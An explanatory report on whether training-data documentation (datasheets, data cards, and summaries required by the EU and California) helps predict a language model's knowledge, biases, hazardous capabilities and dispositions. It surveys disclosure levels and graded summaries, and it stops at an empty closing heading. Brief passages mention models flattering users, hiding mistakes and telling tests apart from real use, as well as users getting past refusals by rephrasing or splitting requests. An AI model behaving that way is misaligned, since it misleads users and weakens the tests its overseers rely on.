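# Training data documentation and disclosure as evidence about a model's likely behavior

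## Training data, its documentation and what it means to predict a model from it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its abilities from the text it is trained on. Its developer collects a corpus, a body of text or other material, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Training data documentation is any written description of this material, from a one-page summary to a full inventory. Some developers publish datasheets or data cards, and since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content.

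Regulators, customers and researchers rarely see a model's training data, so they may have only a description of it. Some predictions from a description are easy, such as that a model trained on no Korean text will not write Korean. Whether it supports subtler predictions depends on how detailed it is, which property is being predicted, and what the reader could have guessed without it.

### How a language model is made

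A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through the corpus predicting each next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

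$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

The loss on a token is about 0.69 when the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when the probability was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the loss.

This procedure does not separate facts from whatever else the text contains. To finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, a model has to learn a fact about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin pair this example with a sentence in which a professor is "he", and point out that a model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only with men. Because the same procedure produces both the knowledge and the bias, it seems plausible that someone who knew the text could predict how the model would behave.

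Pretraining is only the first stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the whole sequence in a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with shrinking weight updates, to improve particular skills such as math. After a short stage on long documents, the team moved to post-training, which shapes how the model responds. They trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. The model generates much of the text used in that last step, so a list of collected documents does not cover it.

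The size of a training stage is a poor guide to its influence. Mid-training used less than 2 percent as much text as pretraining, but Ettinger and colleagues saved question-and-answer material for the later stages partly because it has an outsized effect on test results.

During training the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and scores them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

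Two training runs on the same corpus produce different models if they use different random seeds. The seed is the number that sets the computer's random choices, and it determines the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five small model sizes, and reports that training was highly consistent, with some outlier runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of one set-up averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across a group of benchmarks, so a half-point gap between two such models could come from the seed alone.

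### Four levels of disclosure

Descriptions of training data differ mostly in how finely they divide it. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU's template, and from the *Olmo 3* paper.

| Level | What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad categories | "general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code, and other text" (OpenAI) |
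| 2 | Named sources | "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." (OpenAI) |
| 3 | Sources with proportions and filtering rules | Math web pages: 152 billion tokens, 2.56% of the mix, keeping only pages with a quality score of at least 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) |
| 4 | The full searchable data with training code | "Pretrain: Dolma 3 Mix", with "Training Code: OLMo-core" (Ettinger and colleagues) |

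Levels 1 and 2 are coarse disclosure. They give categories, sources and broad sizes, but not the proportions or the documents. At level 4, the line of text only points to a download, which contains the information. A model whose training data is disclosed this fully is an open-data model.

Coarse disclosure can make two rival products look almost the same. OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option in the template, and named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same box ticked and lists the same archive, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host code and data. The summaries differ elsewhere, since OpenAI lists audio and video and Anthropic does not. But the text entries are of very little use for forecasting how the two models will differ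 in what they know or how they write.

A source's name also doesn't determine what text a model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left about 38.8 billion, all in English, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. "Text from Common Crawl" would accurately describe both the original collection and the remaining documents, which were under 4 percent of it. They then changed the proportions of the sources. Their pool of source material held 137 billion tokens of code and the training mix held 409 billion, so the code was repeated about three times, while the web text shrank by almost half. This change in proportions appears in level 3 documentation but not in a level 2 list.

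Level 4 also has a small gap, because the published Olmo 3 mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, though they include all the tokens used. Someone with these files can search for any particular document, which is impossible with a summary.

### What an outsider may want to predict

Knowledge and skills are the easiest to trace from training text to model. Someone with the corpus can check whether a fact appears in it and count how often, and can test the model with questions that have right answers.

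Social and political bias is more diffuse because it comes from associations spread over a vast number of unremarkable sentences. Post-training can change what a model expresses without removing the underlying association. Jurafsky and Martin cite work in which models trained on text filtered for toxicity were somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity. A reader who sees "filtered for safety" in a summary cannot tell how large either effect was.

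The third target is hazardous capability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a break-in to a computer network. This depends partly on knowledge, but much of that knowledge is ordinary biology and programming, which a developer wants to keep. Refusal training also makes this capability harder to assess, because a model that declines to answer may still have it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

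Dispositions are tendencies in how a model behaves across situations, such as flattering the user or hiding a mistake, as distinct from what it knows or can do. Developers use post-training largely to set dispositions, so the scoring rules may matter as much as any document in the training data. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what the company intends, to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If that is right, a description of the data leaves out the part of the cause that lies in the grading. Forecasts are therefore probably less accurate for dispositions than for knowledge, though this is a guess from how training works and needs checking against results.

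### Three grades of evidence

Much of the evidence that data predicts behavior comes from inside a single model. A researcher counts how many documents in the corpus mention each of a thousand facts, and finds that the model gets the frequently mentioned ones right more often. This is a correlation across items within one model. In its simplest form the relation is

$$s_{m,i} = a_m + b\,\log c_{m,i} + \text{error}$$

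where $s_{m,i}$ is how well model $m$ does on fact $i$, $c_{m,i}$ is the number of documents in its corpus that mention the fact, and $a_m$ is the model's general level. A study of one model estimates $b$, the benefit of more mentions.

Even when $b$ is large, a disclosure may not help a reader distinguish between two models. Suppose two developers each disclose only that they used Common Crawl. Without counts, the reader has to forecast the same score for both models on every fact. The correlation explains why each model knows more about Virginia Woolf than about an obscure novelist, but it doesn't help the reader decide which model knows the obscure novelist better. For that, the disclosures would have to show how $c_{m,i}$ differs between the corpora. The models might also differ in $a_m$, which a study of one model cannot vary.

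*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected the published features of 92 models and related them to benchmark results. Models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their data did better at programming and worse on several tests of everyday language. The code may not explain this correlation, because developers who choose more code may also differ in other ways, such as having built their models later and with better methods. The paper describes its analysis as observational for this reason.

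A data ablation deals with that problem. The experimenter compares otherwise identical models trained with and without some part of the data, or with different amounts of it. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, training models with 460 million weights on varied mixtures, and the results largely agreed with their correlations. The exception was one measure of truthfulness, on which a model trained on 50 percent web text did slightly better than one trained on 30 percent, contrary to the predicted trend.

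Ablations need to be repeated with several seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests the effect of training first on an artificial language of matched brackets. The average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds, well above the half-point noise. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that the bracket training either hurt or helped grammar.

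An ablation shows that the data caused the difference between the models, at least at the size tested, which is usually small. It does not show that readers could have predicted the difference from a published description, because a coarse disclosure tells them less about what changed than the experimenter knew.

### When a disclosure is informative

A forecast can be accurate and owe nothing to the description of the data. Anyone would guess that a very large model with high test scores knows a good deal of chemistry. The fair comparison is with what an outsider could predict anyway, so the test is this: a disclosure is informative if it improves a forecast that already uses the model's size, its training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training it) and its benchmark scores. For a property $y$ and a disclosure $D$, the condition is

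$$E\,|y - f(\text{size, compute, scores}, D)| \;<\; E\,|y - f(\text{size, compute, scores})|$$

with the error measured on models that played no part in fitting the forecast.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison. They fitted one forecast on model size and number of training tokens, which together largely determine compute, and another that could also use features of the data and the architecture. The figures below are the average errors, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting, alongside the error from guessing the median score.

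| Benchmark | Median guess | Size and tokens | With added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (finishing a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| MMLU (with five worked examples) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The added features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark in the study, by between 3 and 28 percent, but model size and the number of training tokens accounted for most of the total improvement. On GSM8K, those two cut the error from 15.65 points to 6.04, and all the other features together removed less than one more point.

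Even this result probably overstates how much documentation helps prediction. Some of the added features described the architecture, and others came from classifying text sampled from the model, which requires access to the model. The simpler forecast also left out benchmark scores, and a model's scores on one test help a lot in predicting its scores on another. All 92 models were only pretrained, so the study doesn't show how post-training affects a forecast.

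An outsider may lack the baseline as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers by a Stanford-led team, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and finds companies most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that many companies do not disclose basic information about the model itself. A rough data size could then be useful merely as a substitute for the missing compute figure, which is much less useful than revealing something about the data's content.

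### Why forecast a model that one can test

Once a model exists, the obvious way to learn how it behaves is to test it, so a forecast from its training data is useful only if it provides something that testing does not.

A prediction can also be made before the main training run, which is expensive. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, that run took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. To choose their data mixture, the Olmo team first trained many models of 30 million weights, each on different proportions of data. They fitted a formula that predicts performance from the proportions and picked the mixture with the best predicted result. An outsider could attempt the same before a release, but only if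 they knew the proportions, which means level 3 or better.

Rare behavior is another case. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing, since $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.90$, while ten million users with one conversation each would encounter it about a hundred times in total. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes in its change log that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Searching the corpus for material that might cause the behavior does not depend on luck in the same way, although it requires level 4.

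Even a coarse description of training data may help testers think of properties that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic lists Basque and Breton among the languages in Claude Opus 5's data. A tester who reads that might check whether the model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Breton as in English, although they couldn't predict the result from the list.

Tests also have faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, and notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Some benchmark scores are inflated because the questions were in the training data. This inflation directly affects the baseline forecast, and someone with access to the corpus can search it for the questions.

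## Datasheets and data cards

Researchers proposed standard forms for describing datasets several years before any law required a summary of training data. They mainly wanted to help engineers choose suitable data, so a reader who wants to predict a language model's behavior is using the forms for a slightly different purpose.

### From electronic components to datasets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, in which the makers answer more than fifty questions. The questions were meant to help makers reflect on their work, ideally before collecting any data, and to help users choose a dataset that suited their task.

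The second purpose is to help predict a model's behavior. Gebru and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to do well in conditions that don't match its training data. They cite three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs and were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men, but had error rates of up to 33 percent for darker-skinned women. A buyer might have anticipated this gap from a count of the training photographs by group.

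The analogy with electronics is weakest for prediction. An electronic datasheet reports measurements of a component's behavior, which an engineer can put into the equations of circuit theory. A dataset's datasheet mostly records how people made the dataset, and no comparable equations exist for predicting a model's behavior from its training data. Gebru and colleagues don't claim such predictive power for datasheets. They write that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and that dataset makers cannot anticipate every use.

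*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes that researchers record the variety of language in a dataset and the demographics of its speakers. Bender and Friedman were concerned that developers build technology with language from some populations and then offer it to others, and they wanted researchers to be more precise about how far their results generalize. From a data statement, readers can predict fairly confidently that a system will work less well for people who write differently from those in its data.

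The Dataset Nutrition Label, from Holland and colleagues, gives statistics computed from the data, such as how often each value of a variable occurs and how often two values occur together (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) describes the label's purpose as helping engineers check for problems during model development.

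Data cards are shorter than datasheets and came out of industry. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset, developed while writing 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. The cards summarize the essential facts for people making decisions about a dataset, with an emphasis on reasons and context that can't be inferred from the data. Participants in the studies also wanted to know whether a missing answer was secret or unknown. This matters for forecasting because an auditor can ask a developer for a number it is withholding, but not for one it never calculated.

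### What the questions can predict

Gebru and colleagues sort their questions into seven groups, which differ a lot in how much they help with a forecast.

| Questions | An answer could help predict | It would not help predict |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it, who paid | Which tasks a model will handle well | Which facts it knows |
| Composition: what the items are, how many there are, what is missing, offensive or sensitive | Languages, subjects and skills; worse performance for groups with little data | The strength of a bias, unless the answer includes counts |
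| Collection: how, when and from whom | The latest events a model can know about | Tone or honesty |
| Preprocessing: what the makers removed, changed or labeled | Gaps where the makers removed material | How large those gaps are |
| Uses: past uses, suitable and unsuitable tasks | Results like those of earlier models trained on the same data | Behavior on tasks that nobody has tried |
| Distribution: who can get the data, and on what terms | Nothing directly, though readers can search a public dataset themselves | Knowledge, bias or dispositions |
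| Maintenance: corrections, deletions, versions | Whether the description matches the version a model was trained on | Anything about that version's content |

A datasheet's questions about past uses may be underrated, though composition is the obvious place to look. If other developers have trained models on the same corpus and published the results, those results are the closest thing a dataset has to the test results on an electronic component's datasheet.

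The datasheet form barely covers hazardous capability. The closest question, in the section on distribution, is whether export controls apply. Another question covers offensive, insulting or threatening content, but that would not include a laboratory protocol for growing a virus. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already contain some of the information relevant to security and need only a few more questions. A question about hazardous subjects would be just as easy to add, though answering it for a web corpus would take a lot of work.

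None of the groups directly covers dispositions. Filling in a datasheet for each set of post-training examples would help, but the form has no place for the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning.

### The Pile as an example

The Pile is an 825 GiB (about 886 GB) collection of text that volunteers at the research group EleutherAI built for training language models. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answer Gebru and colleagues' questions about the collection, often separately for each of its 22 sources. The table below shows what a reader could forecast about a model trained only on the Pile.

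| Forecast | What the datasheet offers | Counts still needed |
|---|---|---|
| It writes English far better than other languages | The corpus is predominantly English, with 4.59 GiB of multilingual European Parliament minutes | None, unless the forecast is about one particular language |
| It knows nothing of events after September 2020 | Collection had ended by then | None |
| It handles medical vocabulary well | 110 GiB of medical papers and abstracts, 13% of the raw text | The share after weighting |
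| It can write code | 95 GiB of files from GitHub | Amount per programming language, to say which ones |
| It knows a particular minor novelist | 196,640 books in one source, without titles | Documents that mention the novelist |
| It associates certain jobs with men | Confirmation that several sources discuss gender | How often each job appears with each gender |
| It can produce insults | Offensive content is "probably" in 20 of the 22 sources | The share of such text, to say how readily |
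| It knows about dangerous pathogens | The number of medical papers, but not their subjects | Documents on each pathogen and technique |
| It flatters its users | Nothing | Counts alone would probably not settle it |

Without further counts of the training data, a reader can make only broad forecasts about a model, and some of these are easy to guess anyway. For example, most large language models write good English. The training data's end date is more useful because a reader can't infer it from the model's size or benchmark scores.

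Even the medical forecast is less certain than it looks, because the datasheet lists raw sizes and the dataset's makers gave some sources extra weight by repeating them. Biderman and colleagues refer readers to a figure in another paper for the weighted sizes. They also put 0.1 percent of the data at about 1.4 GiB, which would make the weighted corpus around 1,400 GiB, so the repetition was presumably considerable.

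"Datasheet for the Pile" is unusually candid. Biderman and colleagues write that they have "no idea" how representative any of the sources is, and that they don't know how the movie subtitles were collected. Two answers still have a placeholder for the date a source was copied. They call it "impractical" to check every text, and it's hard to see how they could have done much better by hand.

### Whether people use the forms

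An experiment by Boyd is the most direct evidence that a datasheet changes what readers notice. She gave 23 machine learning engineers an unfamiliar dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Their imaginary client was a chain of jewelry stores that wanted to recognize repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior" on camera. The data was a sample of 171 photographs of faces, which she had deliberately skewed so that about 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed people who appeared to be white. Engineers who received a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those who did not, and relied on it heavily to work out what the problems were.

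This is good evidence that documentation directs attention, although the sample was small. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many participants were probably already thinking about racial bias. Boyd tested whether engineers noticed a problem, not whether they could predict a finished model's error rates, which would have been harder. The skew was also visible to anyone who scrolled through the photographs. A reader can't scroll through a corpus of billions of documents, so a good datasheet would be more useful there, but its makers would also be less likely to know about the skew.

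Outside experiments, documentation is often thin. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who tried answering datasheet questions. It describes current approaches to data documentation as "largely ad hoc and myopic".

The large surveys mostly cover Hugging Face, where developers can attach a card to each model or dataset. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of 74,970 model pages had cards in October 2022, or about 43 percent, though the paper prints 44.2. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so popular models were more likely to have one.

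An estimated quarter of the cards, or roughly one model page in ten, described the training data, because about 74 percent of the cards had a section on training and about 33 percent of those sections described the data. The true share may be a little higher, since some developers may have described the data under another heading.

Dataset cards showed a similar divide in March 2023. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 30.9 percent of 24,065 datasets had a non-empty card. Among these, 86.0 percent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, only 2.1 percent of the text dealt with social impact, biases and limitations.

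*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets that first appeared in 2023. About 95 percent of the datasets had a description of tasks people had already used them for, but only 39 percent had an account of how the makers sampled, cleaned or labeled the data, and 2 percent named unsuitable uses. Makers seem to document what helps people use a dataset and leave out what might discourage them. A reader should therefore not assume that a dataset is unbiased because its documentation doesn't mention bias.

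Newer figures are not much better. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 98,000 bills of materials, machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Only 39 percent included any information about datasets. The share was 65 percent for models that cited a paper and 35 percent for the rest. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found that over 90 percent covered architecture, evaluation and computing requirements, which suggests that developers can document technical subjects when they have the information at hand. These surveys provide little evidence about the largest commercial developers, whose EU summaries follow a different template.

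Datasheets and data cards are still recommended. A standard proposed in September 2025, which *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses as a reference, includes a template for documenting datasets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organizations to require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries.

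### Corpora that nobody has read

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on two small labeled datasets, one of faces and one for classifying text as positive or negative. The labels in such datasets determine what a model will learn to do, and the makers can inspect much of the data. A web corpus has no labels, and people may use a model trained on it for almost anything.

Nobody can read a large training corpus in full. The Pile has 211 million documents. At one minute per document, a person reading 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,760 years to finish. Ai2's data card for Dolma 3 Pool, the source material for the Olmo 3 models, lists 9.97 billion documents, which would take about 83,000 years. Many datasheet questions also assume that a dataset's makers were in contact with the people in the data. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that makers who scrape websites often have no way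 to ask those people about their background or consent.

The Dolma card is much shorter than the Pile's datasheet. It gives token and document counts for six sources and has no section on bias or limitations. It also opens with a warning that it describes the pool of data before mixing. Math web pages make up 0.37 percent of that pool, about a seventh of their share in the training mix, so the card is a poor basis for forecasting math skill. The card for *Bolmo Mix*, also from Ai2, avoids this problem by listing the tokens per source in a mix that the team used for training. It adds that the models saw about 39.3 billion of the mix's 172.7 billion tokens.

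One reply is that a program can count languages, dates, duplicates and mentions of a name across an entire corpus, which would supply many of the missing numbers in the Pile table. Some evidence suggests that automation helps get forms filled in. Rondina and colleagues found statistics for every dataset they examined on Kaggle and OpenML, where the page structure includes them, and for none on Hugging Face. In Liang and colleagues' survey, software had apparently written 85 percent of the sections on environmental impact.

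Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because filling in the form gives a dataset's makers an occasion to reflect. That is a reasonable objection if the aim is better datasets, but it matters little to an outsider forecasting a model's behavior, who can use automated counts of a dataset's contents whether or not anyone reflected on them. Automation can't replace the whole form, however, because a program can't recover from the text why the makers chose one source over another, which is the sort of fact that Pushkarna and colleagues wanted on their cards.

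Statistics for text are harder to design than statistics for a table. A program can check all 190 pairs of columns in a 20-column table. Text has no columns, so someone has to decide what to count, and a program that sorts documents by subject or offensiveness will make mistakes. Still, developers already do some of this sorting for their own purposes. Ai2 divides the web pages in its Dolma pool into topic folders, including one for science, math and technology, but its card gives only a single total. Adding the size of each folder would take a few more lines. A company that keeps its corpus secret could also publish sizes by topic without releasing any documents, although outsiders would have to trust its numbers.

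## Legally required summaries in the European Union and California

Datasheets are voluntary, but the European Union has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. These laws apply to the large commercial developers that surveys of model cards reveal little about. But the European Commission designed its summary form mainly for copyright holders, which explains much of what the form leaves out.

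### Whom the European summary is for

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), including open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form that providers must use. The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

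The notice's main aim is to help people enforce their rights. These people include copyright holders, who need to know that their work was used before they can object, as well as consumers and people whose personal data developers collected. The next two aims relate to predicting a model's behavior. Companies that build products on a model should be able to assess how diverse its data is, to guard against discrimination and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. Researchers should be able to evaluate a model's limitations and the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The Commission also hopes to make markets more competitive, for instance by revealing when a developer trained one model on the outputs of another.

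The AI Act does not give these aims equal weight. The passage that explains the duty names copyright holders but not researchers. It also calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", but forecasting needs technical detail.

### The template, field by field

| Field | What the developer gives | What a reader can infer about the model |
|---|---|---|
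| Size, separately for text, images, audio and video | One of three ranges. For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | Which kinds of material it learned from, and very roughly how much |
| Content and languages | A general description, with attention to the EU's official languages | Languages it has seen, but not how well it will write them |
| Latest collection date | Month and year | The latest events it can know about from training |
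| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest | A fair amount about content, where readers can download the dataset |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Almost nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description | Subjects in which the developer wanted more data |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Subjects, regions and styles of writing |
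| User data | Yes or no, and which services it came from | Perhaps the everyday tasks it has practiced |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and which models generated it | Possibly some habits of the models named |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data from hired experts | Skills the developer tried to teach |
| Copyright opt-outs | How the developer respects them | Publishers whose material may be missing |
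| Removal of illegal content | A general description of the measures | That such material is probably rarer, but not how much remains |

The size ranges are too wide to distinguish most models. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard compared 11 models in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top range, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion weights. Developers may give a figure instead of a range, but only Bria, which makes image generators, had done so, reporting "up to 19.2 billion tokens" and 479 million images.

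Developers must name large public datasets, defined as those that exceed 3 percent of all the public data of the same kind used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. This is a serious gap for predicting a model's behavior because small datasets can matter a lot, as the mid-training data did for Olmo 3. Readers also don't learn what share of the whole corpus was public, so a named dataset might supply most of a model's text or very little of it.

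The list of scraped domains is the most promising field for forecasting. A reader could visit the sites, sample their pages and estimate which subjects appear most in the training data. But the developer doesn't have to say how much text came from each site, and small companies have to list only the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list also covers only sites scraped by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would have no domains to list.

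The Commission asks for very little information about licensed data because the copyright holders signed the agreements and already know about them. That makes sense if copyright holders are the readers, but everyone else learns only that at least one agreement exists. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a developer that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data would tick the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

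The field on illegal content covers material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content, and the Commission excludes "data selection practices" from it. Because virology papers are legal, a developer that removed them to make its model less dangerous would not report the removal in this field, which readers can easily mistake for a safety disclosure.

Under paragraph 22 of the notice, developers do not have to reveal "the exact mix and composition of data sources". This omission is deliberate, and it matters more than any other for predicting a model's behavior. A developer could carefully fill in every field and still name its sources without giving their proportions, so even a complete summary is coarse disclosure, at about level 2 of the four levels described earlier.

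### What developers have written

Large developers often disclose less than the template calls for. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists only categories for GPT-6 Astra, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals". A reader can infer from these that the model was trained on technical writing, but would have assumed that anyway. The template's question on licensed data offers only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added and ticked a box marked "Other", with a comment about its "broad partnerships". It describes its other private data as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

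Taken literally, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's training included "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" sets no cutoff date for the rest of the data. OpenAI gives more detail in a few other answers, where it names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data and says that experienced professionals helped create examples of real office work. A reader might predict from this that the model is good at office work, though benchmark scores would probably support the same prediction. The answers do little to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its predecessor, since OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has nearly the same wording.

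Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is even vaguer. Google names no public dataset, not even Common Crawl, and refers instead to the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It repeats this phrase where it should list domains. The document covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't help anyone predict how they differ. The Commission allows a shared document if the models' summaries would be identical. The most specific entry concerns private datasets, which Google says include educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics.

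Some smaller developers disclose more. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, used an optional comment field to explain that the data for its Bielik model centers on Polish and EU law and administration and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. This suggests to a reader that the model can handle at least some Kashubian, which general benchmark scores would be unlikely to show. The summary still covers only part of the data, because Bielik is a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral, and the Commission's rules require a developer that modifies someone else's model to describe only the data it added.

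### Counting and grading the summaries

By January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found five summaries, including SpeakLeash's (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. One was a Microsoft file that the researchers weren't sure the company meant as a summary. In it, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

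The numbers have since grown a lot. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that needed a summary according to the group's preliminary analysis but for which the group could not find one. There is no central register, so some of the missing summaries may exist where the group has not looked.

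To grade a summary, the group breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a date and whether its links lead anywhere relevant. An evaluator gives each answer a score $s_i$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and each question has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 25 according to its importance. The percentage is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

summed over the questions that apply to the model. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward transparency, and those about accessibility and comprehension count toward usefulness. For the first five summaries, one person did the scoring and another checked it. A score of 95 or more earns an A+, 50 is enough for a C, and anything below 25 is an F.

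| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small open developers get nearly all the high grades. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI scored above a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. Small developers often have less to describe. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, reports using only public datasets for Apertus and running no crawler of its own. Small developers may also risk less by disclosing their sources, since large developers face copyright lawsuits in which a detailed list of sources could become evidence.

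"Usefulness" in these grades means usefulness to people exercising their rights, and the grades do not measure how well a summary predicts a model's behavior. The weights in the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* reflect this, with 5 for giving contact details and 3 for giving the size of the text data. Bria scored 87 percent for transparency and 95 percent for usefulness, but its model was trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A forecaster would learn far less from such a summary than the grade suggests.

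The AI Accountability Lab also assumes that a developer's answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself. Its evaluation *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 18 percent for completeness and 100 percent for correctness on public datasets. The 100 percent means only that the evaluators found no contradiction in the little that Anthropic wrote.

### How the summaries meet the Commission's aims

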